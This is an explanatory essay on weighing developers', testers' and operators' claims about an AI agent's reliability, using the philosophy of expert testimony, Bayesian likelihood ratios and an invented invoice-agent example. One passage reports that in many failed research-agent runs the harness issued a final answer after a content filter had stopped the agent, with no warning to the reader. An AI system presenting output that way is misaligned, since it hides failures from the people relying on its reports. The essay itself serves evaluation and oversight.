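# Whose Attestations About an AI Agent's Reliability Should Count, and Why

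## Three kinds of people who vouch for an AI agent, and what each can see

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and instructions that let it carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot that explains how to pay a bill, an agent can open the accounts system, find the bill and pay it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that assembles what the model reads, calls the tools, keeps track of the work and schedules checks. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 widely used agents. To be included, a product had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into parts, change things outside the conversation, and cope with loosely worded requests.

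People deciding whether to rely on an AI agent can rarely test it thoroughly, so they depend on attestations. An attestation is a statement by an identifiable party, offered for others to rely on, that an agent does or does not behave as required. The IEC, which sets international standards for electrical technology, defines the word more strictly. Under its definition, an attestation must follow a review of whether the product meets specified requirements, and it gives assurance but not a legal guarantee. The looser sense is more useful for AI agents because buyers also act on statements that don't meet the IEC's definition, such as a customer's praise in a sales brochure. Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, separates the question of who vouches for a product from how the product should perform, how anyone knows that it does,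 and what assurance remains next week.

### What a percentage leaves out

Reliability is how often an agent does what its user asked, without harmful side effects, over a stated set of tasks and conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions the claim covers) and documented evidence. A success rate alone provides none of these.

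The definition of failure alone can greatly change a reported success rate. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, in which an agent had to fetch and change data held by other programs. On the longest chains, 74% of runs succeeded, excluding two groups of tasks that no model passed. Most of the failed runs had put the data into the correct state and made mistakes only in the final answer, such as a wrong value or a missing field. If the testers had checked only the data, 94% of the same runs would have passed.

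Test results also depend on the tools, prompts, time limits and number of attempts that a tester allows. When Wan and colleagues gave credit for one success in five tries, the 19 models scored between 85% and 92%. When a model had to succeed all five times, scores ranged from 42% to 86%. The stricter figure is the relevant one for an agent that makes payments, since a second try may result in a second payment.

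Sometimes the test tasks are faulty. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was markedly higher on the cleaned set. Their larger complaint is that an average score doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow, whether rephrasing an instruction throws it off, whether its confidence predicts its accuracy, or how much damage its mistakes do. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it runs unattended.

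Another problem with raw error counts is that they aren't adjusted for exposure, which is how much of an agent's behaviour a party has seen, on which tasks, and with what chance of noticing errors. Pan and colleagues show why exposure matters using 479 events from four companies testing self-driving cars in California, where companies report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by total events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

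### From single steps to whole jobs

A success rate also needs a unit, such as steps or jobs. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step right, steps fail independently, and one wrong step spoils the job. A job of *n* steps then succeeds with probability 0.98ⁿ. For twenty steps that is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so the agent fails about one job in three. To finish 98% of its twenty-step jobs, it would have to get about 99.9% of the steps right.

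*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate the longest job an agent can finish at a chosen success rate. The length in steps is ln *s* / ln *p*, where *s* is the success rate and *p* is the accuracy per step. An agent with 98% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of finishing a job of about 34 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99% extends that length to about 69 steps.

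Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. Wan and colleagues measured 93% success on single subtasks. Multiplying each model's own subtask rates along the twenty-step chains predicted 41% success, but they observed 74%. They attributed part of the gap to their grading, which did not recheck every intermediate step, and part to the fact that a model that handles the early parts of a task well tends to handle the later ones well too. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), by contrast, the model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks four times as long, but it achieved 22%. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) accordingly treats independent errors as only a useful baseline. So a buyer cannot calculate a per-job success rate from a per-step one, and somebody has to run whole jobs and count how many succeed.

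### Developers, outside testers and operators

A developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent. It has information such as design methods, version records, and test and error data from before release, which Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) call upstream information in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The businesses that use the agent hold most of the downstream information, which is about what happens once the agent is at work. Kalkar and colleagues add that often nobody collects downstream information, even where a developer runs the product itself.

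A good result helps a developer sell, raise money and launch on time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, see this as a structural conflict of interest, with pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. The conflict does not make a developer's claims false, and a developer whose customers can check a claim later has something to lose by exaggerating. Developers usually report their tests and a model's known risks in a system card, which they publish with the model. Many cards cover the model without the tools and instructions that turn it into an agent. Only four of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025 had a card of their own.

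An outside tester is a person or organization outside the developer that evaluates the agent, whether paid, invited or uninvited. How much the tester can learn depends on what the developer lets it see or use, such as unreleased models, reasoning records, internal documents and staff. Brundage and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, which is what most outside evaluations have, the tester can only send requests and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal material, and white-box access opens up everything.

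How far others can trust a tester depends on its independence, meaning freedom from the assessed party's influence over appointment, pay, access, method and publication. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines a third party more strictly, as independent of the users' interests as well. Access and independence are hard to combine because the developer grants the access. Kalkar and colleagues describe developers who withheld details of their models and demanded results at very short notice, and they see tension over what testers may publish. A tester who gives an unfavorable report may not be invited back. Uninvited testers don't face that risk, but they work with the public product, and they may get more attention for reporting a striking failure than an ordinary success. Testers publish evaluation reports, or leaderboards that rank many agents on the same tasks. Staufer and colleagues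 found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents they studied.

An operator is an organisation that uses the agent for its own tasks or offers it to its customers. Operators see far more ordinary jobs than any tester does, along with the corrections and complaints that follow, but they see little of the model. Some cannot even access their own records. Kalkar and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside software company for data about its algorithmic system, failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely information. Staufer and colleagues describe agents that a business configures for itself, such as HubSpot's Breeze, as joint products in which neither the platform nor the business can see the other's contribution.

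An operator also learns of an error only if someone notices it, and the agent may give no warning. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by research agents. An agent or a checking tool had flagged that the work had gone off course in only 31% of them. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the harness had issued a final answer anyway. A clerk who reads only the answers has no obvious reason to suspect the ones from those 26 runs.

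The manager who chose the agent wants the choice to look wise, and a firm that resells the agent profits from sales, so both have a reason to overstate its reliability. A firm that wants its money back has a reason to understate it.

| Party | Sees best | Mostly cannot see | What it gains or loses | Usual form of attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, unreleased versions, full internal test records | Customers' tasks and the consequences of errors there | Gains sales, investment and an on-time launch; loses trust if customers disprove the claim | System card |
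| Outside tester | Behaviour on tasks it chose and graded | Whatever the developer withholds; customers' daily work | A good report may protect access and contracts; a bad one may bring attention | Evaluation report, leaderboard |
| Operator | Real jobs in large numbers, corrections, complaints | The model's internals; errors that nobody noticed | A good report justifies the purchase or helps resale; a bad one may support a refund | Customer statement |

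### An invented example: the invoice agent

Suppose a wholesaler is considering using an agent to process its incoming invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order, enters it in the accounts and schedules the payment. The developer says it succeeds 98% of the time. An outside tester tried it on 200 tasks the developer had not seen, and it succeeded on 180, or 90%. An operator, another firm that already uses the agent, reports ten known errors in 10,000 jobs, which would be a success rate of 99.9% if there were no others.

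The three statements could differ without anyone lying. Luck is a poor explanation for the gap between developer and tester, since an agent with a 2% failure rate would fail about four of 200 tasks and this one failed twenty. But the parties may have measured different things. The developer may have used clean, typed invoices like those it had while building the agent, and allowed a second attempt after a failure. The tester may have deliberately chosen difficult cases, such as faded scans, foreign currencies and duplicate bills, and counted a wrong tax code as a failure where the developer did not. The operator may get the same monthly bills from forty suppliers and hear of a mistake only when a supplier complains. If the true error rate there were 2%, the operator would have missed another 190 errors. The statements may also describe different versions of the agent, if they were made months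 apart.

The wholesaler needs to ask whether each party knows how reliable the agent is, whether the party would say so if the agent were unreliable, and whether the party's statement covers the wholesaler's use.

Whether a party knows how reliable an agent is depends on how much of the agent's work it has seen and what it had access to. The operator's statement is based on fifty times as many jobs as the tester's. But the tester's 200 tasks may be better evidence of how often the agent goes wrong if the tester compared every result with a correct answer and the operator waited for complaints.

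Whether someone vouching for an agent would report a bad result depends on their interests and on who controls publication. The wholesaler can judge this by imagining that the agent had done badly and working out what each party would then have published. If the developer would have found a more favorable set of tasks and announced 98% anyway, the announcement is not evidence. Its likelihood ratio (the chance of the report if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false) is one. A tester may know of a serious failure but have signed a contract that lets the developer remove it from the report.

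A finding holds only for the version and setting tested, so even a knowledgeable and honest party may be talking about something other than the wholesaler's agent. Kalkar and colleagues describe an evaluation boundary that includes the version, connected tools, permitted uses, people involved and operating environment. They would not automatically extend a finding to another customer or workflow, still less to a whole brand. Pan and colleagues want the affected parts retested whenever someone changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow. Brundage and colleagues say an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, so they propose stating the assumptions behind each finding and treating the finding as expired when those assumptions no longer hold.

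The wholesaler would therefore want to know which version of the agent the operator runs, what instructions it gives the agent, how many of its invoices are scans, and whether a clerk approves payments before they go out. If a clerk does, the ten errors in 10,000 reflect the work of both the agent and the clerk, and a wholesaler that plans to use the agent without a clerk can't tell from that figure how many errors to expect.

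## How a non-expert can choose between experts: the philosophy of testimony

The wholesaler with three different figures for one invoice agent has an old problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone who only claims to be one. Philosophers now discuss this problem as part of the study of testimony, meaning what people learn from the word of others.

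Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts from the fact that a layperson has not done the research behind an expert's claim, often could not do it, and may not understand the evidence when an expert explains it. Hardwig believes that relativity physics is correct, though he can't follow the mathematics in the books that support it. He argues that such a belief is still rational if the layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for it. These reasons about the expert show that somebody has done the necessary work, but they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A chain of people relying on one another therefore has to end with someone who has the evidence. If a reseller quotes a trade magazine that took its 98% from the developer, the wholesaler has only one source for that figure, the developer.

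Hardwig's uncomfortable conclusion is that laypeople should defer to those they recognize as experts. Asking good questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, and checking one expert means relying on another. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder beliefs. But Hardwig leaves open what a patient should do when two doctors disagree, and the wholesaler is in that patient's position.

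### Trust by default or for a reason

Philosophers disagree about whether a stranger's word deserves belief without any evidence that the stranger is reliable. Non-reductionists think it does, unless the hearer has a reason to doubt it. Reductionists think the hearer needs positive reasons to consider the stranger reliable, and that those reasons must not come from testimony.

Both sides face counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of an anonymous blogger, whom default trust would allow a reader to believe simply because nothing counts against the blogger. But if hearers always need positive reasons, small children could not learn from their parents, and a traveller could not rely on directions from a passer-by. Reductionists who want evidence that testimony in general is reliable also face a regress, because checking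 one person's word usually means taking someone else's. A narrower version of reductionism requires only reasons to trust this speaker on this subject. Someone who has visited a friend after each announcement of a new puppy, and found a puppy every time, has such reasons. Under one compromise between the two sides, weak reasons are enough if the speaker really is reliable.

Goldman thinks the dispute matters little once two experts contradict each other. Even if a hearer has a default right to believe each expert, he has no right to believe both, so he has to learn something about them. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

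Goldman assumes that the novice can see that the two experts' claims are incompatible. With AI agents, this is often unclear. The developer's 98% and the tester's 90% may each be correct for a different set of invoices, in which case the wholesaler has no disagreement to settle.

### The novice and the witness

Goldman's novice either has no opinions about the subject or is not confident enough in them to use them to judge the experts, and has no time to become an expert. Goldman compares this novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime but can find out how good each witness's eyesight is and whether each was at the scene, since even an honest witness who was somewhere else can't help.

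The comparison suits AI agents especially well because much of what the three parties report is observation. An operator that waits for complaints is like a witness who was at the scene but wasn't watching.

Goldman then lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", who judge the experts themselves, including through credentials
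- evidence of interests and biases
- the experts' track records

He doesn't claim the list is complete, and it has no separate entry for the opportunity to observe, which people seem to weigh anyway. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) draws on a review of the evidence by Hugo Mercier, who found that people more readily accept a message from someone with better access to the relevant information. A buyer of an AI agent can use this test now by asking how many of the agent's jobs a party saw, which version did them, and who checked the results.

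### Arguments the novice can follow

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can check whether it is true, and esoteric if the novice cannot. Direct justification requires the novice to have grounds for accepting an argument's premises and to see that they support its conclusion. This is difficult because experts' arguments usually contain many esoteric steps.

Indirect justification requires less of the novice. Suppose one expert has a rebuttal for everything the other says, while the other never answers the first one's evidence. The novice can't judge the rebuttals, but may infer that the first expert knows more, because that would best explain the pattern. Goldman admits that quick, smooth answers are a doubtful sign, since a well-coached witness can give them too. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, argues this point much more forcefully. A good coach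 would train an expert to respond confidently to every objection, even those the expert can't answer, and the novice, by assumption, doesn't follow the content. A developer with a communications department can easily outtalk a small testing group, so a buyer should give little weight to who seems to be winning the argument.

Direct justification is more achievable here than in Goldman's typical case, because a bookkeeper can tell whether an agent entered an invoice correctly. If the tester publishes its 200 invoices, the agent's entries and the grading rules, the wholesaler's bookkeeper can check thirty of the entries. An operator could allow the same check by opening its records, though its suppliers might object. The wholesaler can't check a developer's claim this way if the developer publishes only a percentage.

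Even then, the buyer cannot check some matters for itself, such as whether the developer trained the model on very similar invoices, or whether the tester's tools prevented the agent from doing its best. A buyer can still use arguments today wherever a party shows its work and the buyer understands the task. A retailer that buys an agent to write security software would get much less from reading the results.

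### When agreement adds nothing

It seems natural to count heads. Goldman shows that this can go wrong even when every head belongs to a reliable person.

Let H be a claim, such as that the agent gets 98% of invoices right. Expert X endorses H, and then expert Y does too. The likelihood ratio for the two endorsements together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not-H)]

The first bracket measures how strongly X's testimony alone supports H. The second measures what Y's agreement adds, by comparing how likely Y is to agree with X when H is true with how likely Y is to agree when H is false. If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the figure doesn't depend on whether H is true. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating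 reflector. Y can be reliable and still add nothing, because a perfect disciple is exactly as reliable as the master.

Y's agreement counts if Y had some chance of noticing that X was wrong. Y may have run a separate experiment, or may have gone through X's reasons looking for objections that X had missed. A small group of people who worked separately can therefore outweigh a large group who copied. (Formal models can put numbers on the cases in between.)

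The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume experts are independent unless there is evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field very often get their views from the same person. His caution seems right for AI agents, where a single published number can appear in many sales documents.

Grundmann, in *Experts*, describes Max, who knows no mathematics but is close friends with a famous mathematician, Andrew. Andrew answers all his questions, so Max acquires many true mathematical beliefs. Grundmann uses the story to argue that having true beliefs doesn't make someone an expert. It also shows why someone who has already asked Andrew wouldn't ask Max for a second opinion. A reseller that passes on the developer's 98% figure is in Max's position.

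Outside testers can also be partly dependent. A tester that reruns the developer's own test would catch a false score but not tasks that were too easy. Two testers that use the same faulty tasks, such as those in τ-bench, will make the same mistakes. An operator that checks its own invoices against its own bank statements uses different evidence, so its agreement with a tester counts for more than agreement from a second tester using the same tasks.

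Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that a novice can't judge whether experts are independent enough. Scientists constantly and rightly rely on each other, as when a biologist takes evolutionary theory on trust, and only someone inside a field knows how much reliance is proper there. This is a serious problem for a novice judging a whole science, but a buyer comparing three reports on one agent has an easier job and can start by asking who chose the tasks, who ran them and who graded the answers.

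Appraisal by meta-experts has the same weakness. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. Levy points out that the novice then has to decide which meta-experts to trust. Guerrero adds that some institutions hand out credentials too freely and that professions are slow to expel members.

This source currently provides little evidence about AI agents. A developer's fame is evidence that its staff can build models, but not that they report on them candidly. An operator may have an excellent reputation in the wholesale trade but no skill at finding software errors. Credentials would be most useful for judging testers, but most agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index had no known outside tester.

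### What each party wants the answer to be

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, Goldman thinks the novice may prefer the other. He adds that interests can distort even sincere people's opinions, a possibility that later experiments on conflicts of interest have examined closely. As evidence, he cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports on work sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those on work sponsored by drug companies. The gap may not be due to distortion alone, because companies may choose to sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Under either explanation, a favorable report from a company is weaker evidence than it looks.

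A whole field can also share a bias. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for money might habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders. AI testers could do the same, whatever they think of a particular developer, because they all benefit if people believe testing works.

Information about interests is among the easiest to get, and a buyer can use it today. But it seldom helps the buyer choose between the parties, since the developer, the tester and the operator all have something to gain or lose. Levy makes this point about public controversies, where each side accuses the other of being motivated by money, and the novice can't tell whose incentives distort their testimony more.

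It helps to judge particular statements instead of ranking the parties. When a developer reports that its agent sometimes pays duplicate bills, it is speaking against its own interest, so the wholesaler has good reason to believe the report. The same developer's 98% figure deserves more suspicion. An operator in a dispute over a refund is believable when it says that the agent handled foreign currencies well, because saying so doesn't help its case.

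Buyers have their own interests. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo object that Goldman and his followers assume that novices are competent and unbiased, whereas people tend to accept messages that fit what they already think. A manager who has promised the board savings from automation will probably find the 98% figure very plausible.

### Checking a track record without being an expert

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the novice's best evidence, but the novice would seem to need the expert's knowledge to know that the expert has usually been right.

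His answer is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Hardly anyone in 2001 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner doesn't know which of many possible treatments will fix the engine, but can tell afterwards whether it runs. If someone repeatedly gives answers that turn out right, and there were too many possible answers for lucky guessing, the novice can conclude that this person knows something, without learning what it is. The novice can then extend the trust to people whom the proven expert has trained or recommends.

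An attestation about an AI agent can become checkable in this way. Before buying, the wholesaler can't tell whether the agent will get 98% of its invoices right, but after three months it can count the errors. If buyers kept developers' announcements and compared them with such counts, they would learn which developers tend to exaggerate. They could judge testers by whether the failures they warned of later occurred. Operators seldom predict anything, so buyers would have to judge them by audits of what they reported.

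A record of this kind is evidence about the party making the claims rather than about the agent. Figures for last year's version of an agent are weak evidence about this year's, but if a developer's last four announcements held up, that is some reason to trust its next one. The developer's staff and incentives may also change, though probably less often than its software.

The comparison works only if the announcement is precise enough to be wrong, the buyer and developer mean the same thing by an error, and someone notices the errors. In Levy's example, new brakes that work show that a car mechanic can fit brakes, but not that the old ones needed replacing. If an invoice agent pays a bill twice, the buyer will probably see it on the bank statement, but a wrong tax code may go undetected until an inspection. Guerrero notes that some fields are too young to have track records, or have no agreed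 idea of success. The testing of AI agents has both problems, so buyers mostly can't use this source yet, though they could start collecting track records in a spreadsheet.

### Experts with something to sell

Guerrero thinks philosophers of testimony have studied the wrong cases. Their standard example is a stranger giving directions, who has no special knowledge and no reason to mislead. He focuses on what he calls strategic expertise, where the expert knows far more than the listener, both know this, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for distrust. Doctors, lawyers, politicians and manufacturers often speak in these conditions, and so does anyone selling an AI agent.

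He argues that default trust fails there because it usually rests on the assumption that people mostly tell the truth and mean to inform, which is in doubt. He also argues that a listener doesn't gain knowledge even when an expert knows the truth and states it. Many philosophers hold that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. A wholesaler who believes a developer's true figure of 98% could easily have been wrong if the developer would have announced the same number for a worse agent.

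Guerrero breaks the listener's problem into four questions: whether the speaker is an expert, whether the speaker is more expert than a rival, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether this particular statement is likely to be accurate. Credentials help answer the first two but are of little help in judging sincerity. He calls disclosure of interests a sensible minimum, but says listeners often learn nothing new from it, since everybody knows that a seller wants to sell.

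He proposes judging sincerity by a record of "epistemic integrity". Bad signs include refusing to disclose data or methods, holding back unfavorable results, misrepresenting opponents, and repeating a claim after a public refutation without answering it. A buyer without technical knowledge can already spot some of these, such as when a tester has publicly asked how many attempts the developer allowed and the developer has kept advertising 98% without replying. A clean record proves less than a bad one because, as Grundmann observes, people who know nothing about a subject can also be honest and impartial.

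One of Guerrero's two further remedies is to give experts a stake in being right. His example is the Chinese airline officials who were responsible for preparing their computers for the year 2000 and were in the air when the new year began. A developer that paid its customers for every wrong entry would have a similar stake, and the wholesaler would have less need to judge its honesty. This works only if both sides can observe the errors. A badly chosen target does harm, as when executives whose pay depends on the share price misstate the accounts.

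The other remedy is a public database, run by a neutral body, that lists experts' credentials, past successes and lapses of integrity. Courts or journalists could pick experts from it at random, so that interested parties couldn't choose the one they liked. A register of AI testers could work the same way, with the developer paying for the tester but not choosing it. Guerrero concedes that it would be difficult to keep the information accurate and to fund the project without corrupting it. Random selection also won't remove a bias that all the experts in a field share.

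### Opinions and counted results

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts that an expert's judgment is evidence at all. He argues that it could be evidence only if experts were free of the biases that affect novices, and that they are not. He searched a database of scientific articles for the words "expert", "novice", "bias" and "judgment", found 21 articles and excluded four as irrelevant. None of the other 17 reported that experts were immune to bias. He separately cites an experiment close to the wholesaler's problem, in which both experienced and novice software testers tended to choose tests that would support what they already believed about a program.

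His conclusion is too strong. A search for the word "bias" mostly returns studies of bias, and one of the 17 found experienced clinicians less prone than students to favor evidence for what they already thought. More important, an expert can share a bias with novices and still be right far more often. An expert's word is evidence as long as the expert is more likely to give it when the claim is true than when it is false. Mizrahi also argues, in an earlier paper, that experts facing uncertainty often do no better than novices or chance. That would be more damaging, but it concerns tasks such as forecasting and diagnosis, not a tester's count of correct invoices.

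Mizrahi accepts such a distinction. He wants people to rely on the results of a procedure rather than on an expert's opinion. By that standard, a tester's 180 successes in 200 tasks are evidence, but the same tester's opinion that the agent is ready for unsupervised work is not. Markus Seidel had objected that Mizrahi's earlier argument undermined itself. Mizrahi uses the distinction to reply that he relies on psychologists' experiments, not on their authority.

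But the wholesaler did not watch the test, so it still has to take the tester's word that the procedure went as described. Mizrahi calls this professional trust, and thinks it reasonable to trust scientists to follow a protocol without accepting their opinions. The experiment with the software testers suggests a limit to this trust, because bias can enter through the choice of tests before anyone counts the results. Mizrahi also recommends algorithms and AI systems as alternatives to expert opinion, but that doesn't help someone trying to find out whether an AI system works.

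### Abandoning the problem

Levy agrees with Goldman that people use Goldman's five sources and often gain knowledge by doing so, but he denies that someone who is at a loss can use them to work out whom to trust. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgment on fields other than their own, where they are unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who decides between experts who disagree is doing much the same thing with even less training.

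In his view, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university trusts the people it employs, while someone who distrusts universities trusts other institutions and checks other credentials, perhaps just as conscientiously. People who deny climate change generally do check credentials and funding, but they started from bad sources, so more checking of the same kind would not change their minds.

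Goldman could grant part of this. He calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed" and says he has no procedure for settling every dispute between experts. Grundmann is also pessimistic about most of the criteria, but he offers a starting point that Levy's account would classify as trust already held. Laypeople may take members of a well-functioning scientific community to be experts in a minimal sense and follow their consensus, unless they learn that the community suppresses dissent or tolerates fraud. This is good advice about the climate, but it gives a buyer little help with an agent released last month, because no scientific community has had time to form a consensus about it.

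The better reply for AI agents is that Levy's argument concerns persistent controversies, such as those over climate change and pandemic lockdowns, where people dispute even the signs of success. He allows that a track record can help someone choose between two mechanics. Where the record is plain, he says, the dispute doesn't last, because people have already used the record to settle it. For an agent released last month, there hasn't been time for people to do that. The wholesaler can also get initial evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word by giving the agent a hundred old invoices for which the wholesaler already knows the correct entries. If the results are close to what the tester reported for similar invoices, the wholesaler has its own reason to trust the rest of the tester's findings.

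Checking a hundred invoices won't reveal a fault that occurs once in ten thousand, or one that appears only after an update. Levy's pessimism seems justified for such faults. He proposes changing the environment in which people decide. He points out that when towns grew too large for buyers to know their sellers, governments and trade associations developed other ways to ensure the quality of goods. He wants similar arrangements for expert claims, so that the signs people rely on, such as an institution's endorsement, more often accompany true claims.

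## How far a biased or ill-informed report should move belief: formal models

Goldman used the likelihood ratio to work out what a second expert's agreement adds, and the wholesaler can also use it to work out how far a single report should move its belief. Suppose the wholesaler requires an agent that gets 95% of its invoices right. For simplicity, assume the agent it is considering gets either 95% or 85% right, and that the wholesaler considers the two equally likely before it hears from anyone.

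Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when evidence arrives, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so an even chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. The rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose the developer would say "it passes" with probability 0.98 if the agent met the requirement and 0.80 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.80, or about 1.23, which raises the wholesaler's belief that the agent meets the requirement from 50% to only 55%. Even if the developer has run ten thousand tests and is right, the wholesaler learns little, because it would probably have heard the same thing about an agent that did not meet the requirement.

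If the same developer says "it fails", the ratio is 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1, and belief drops to 9%. An admission against interest deserves so much weight because the developer rarely makes one, and almost never about a good agent.

The second half of that reason matters more than the first. A developer with a new version to sell might criticize the old one even if it worked well. If the chance that it says a good agent fails is 10% instead of 2%, the ratio rises to 0.10 / 0.20 and belief falls only to 33%. The wholesaler should check that the developer has nothing to gain from the criticism before treating it as an admission.

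### The ceiling on praise

These probabilities are invented, and a real buyer could only estimate them. But one of them is enough to set a limit. The likelihood ratio of a favorable report is

P(favorable report | good agent) / P(favorable report | bad agent)

The ratio's numerator is a probability, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of a favorable report when the agent is bad. For a developer that would praise a bad agent 80% of the time, the ceiling is 1 / 0.80 = 1.25, and its praise can raise a 50% belief that the agent is good to at most 56%. More testing doesn't raise this ceiling if the developer would still praise bad agents just as often. If the developer would praise only half of bad agents, the ceiling is 2 and belief can reach 67%. To take a buyer from 50% to 99%, a source must praise no more than about one bad agent in 99.

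A figure like 0.80 may reflect the buyer's uncertainty about what kind of developer it is dealing with. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, examine a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann in which a source is reliable with probability *r* and then always tells the truth. Otherwise it gives a favorable report with probability *a*, whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio of a favorable report is

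[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [(1 − *r*)*a*]

If unreliable sources praise everything, *a* is 1 and the ratio is 1 / (1 − *r*). A wholesaler who thinks one developer in five is candid gets 1.25 again. Five brochures from the same developer give the same ratio as one, because a developer that praises everything would praise its agent in all five.

In this model the listener revises both belief in the claim and trust in the source. After hearing "it passes", the wholesaler should lower its estimate that this developer is candid from 20% to 11%, because a candid developer would say this only half the time, while one who isn't candid would always say it. Trust falls whenever the listener had thought the claim less likely than *a*. People seem to reason somewhat like this. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports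 experiments in which participants revised their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was.

Merdes and colleagues compare this with a model by Erik Olsson that also allows for systematic liars, whose endorsement of a claim is evidence against it. A developer that praises every agent isn't such a liar, because it praises good agents too. Its praise has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a wholesaler who distrusts the developer should ignore the praise rather than conclude that the agent is bad.

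Merdes and colleagues argue that neither model explains how a listener who starts with only testimony can learn how reliable it is. A buyer needs some evidence from another source, and a small amount can be surprisingly useful.

### Five honest trials

Suppose an outside tester gives the agent five typical invoices, would publish the result whatever it was, and sees no failures. A 95% agent handles all five correctly with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, and an 85% agent with probability 0.85⁵, or 44%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, which raises belief from 50% to 64%. The developer's report has a ratio of at most 1.25, even with thousands of trials, and the outside tester would reach about that with two clean trials.

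Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a period without failures as an example of good news about a system whose failure rate is unknown. He defines news as good if it makes everyone more optimistic, whatever they believed before, unless they were already certain. This requires the news to be more likely the better the system is. Trials without failures meet this condition, so an optimist and a pessimist should both become more optimistic after seeing them, though they may still disagree about whether to buy the system.

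A failure moves belief much further than a success. An 85% agent fails three times as often as a 95% agent, so each failure divides the odds by three, and it takes about ten successes to offset one failure. If one of the five trials had failed, belief would have fallen to 34%. The tester's 180 successes in 200 tasks give a ratio of 0.14 and lower belief to 12%, even though a 90% success rate is halfway between 85% and 95%. This assumes the tester's invoices were as easy as the wholesaler's, which they may not have been.

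The five trials are also weaker evidence if the tester would have repeated them until it had a clean set to publish. They do little to distinguish 99.9% reliability from 99%, since the likelihood ratio for five clean trials would be only 1.05.

### When exposure wins

Suppose the wholesaler now worries about a hidden fault that makes an agent pay a supplier twice, once in every 1,000 jobs. There are two ways a party could give a favorable report on an agent with this fault. It could miss the fault, or it could see the fault and hide it. If *m* is the chance of missing it and *h* the chance of hiding it once seen, then

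P(favorable report | bad agent) = *m* + (1 − *m*)*h*

and the ceiling is 1 divided by this sum. Ignorance and bias therefore do the same kind of damage, and a buyer can compare an honest party that has seen little with a biased one that has seen a lot. The table assumes that every party would give a favorable report on an agent without the fault.

| Who reports no double payments | Chance of missing the fault | Chance of hiding it | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from 50% |
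|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, 200 jobs, all checked | 82% | 0 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Developer, 10,000 jobs, all checked | almost 0 | 80% | 1.25 | 56% |
| Operator, 10,000 jobs, notices half of double payments | 0.7% | 0 | 149 | 99% |
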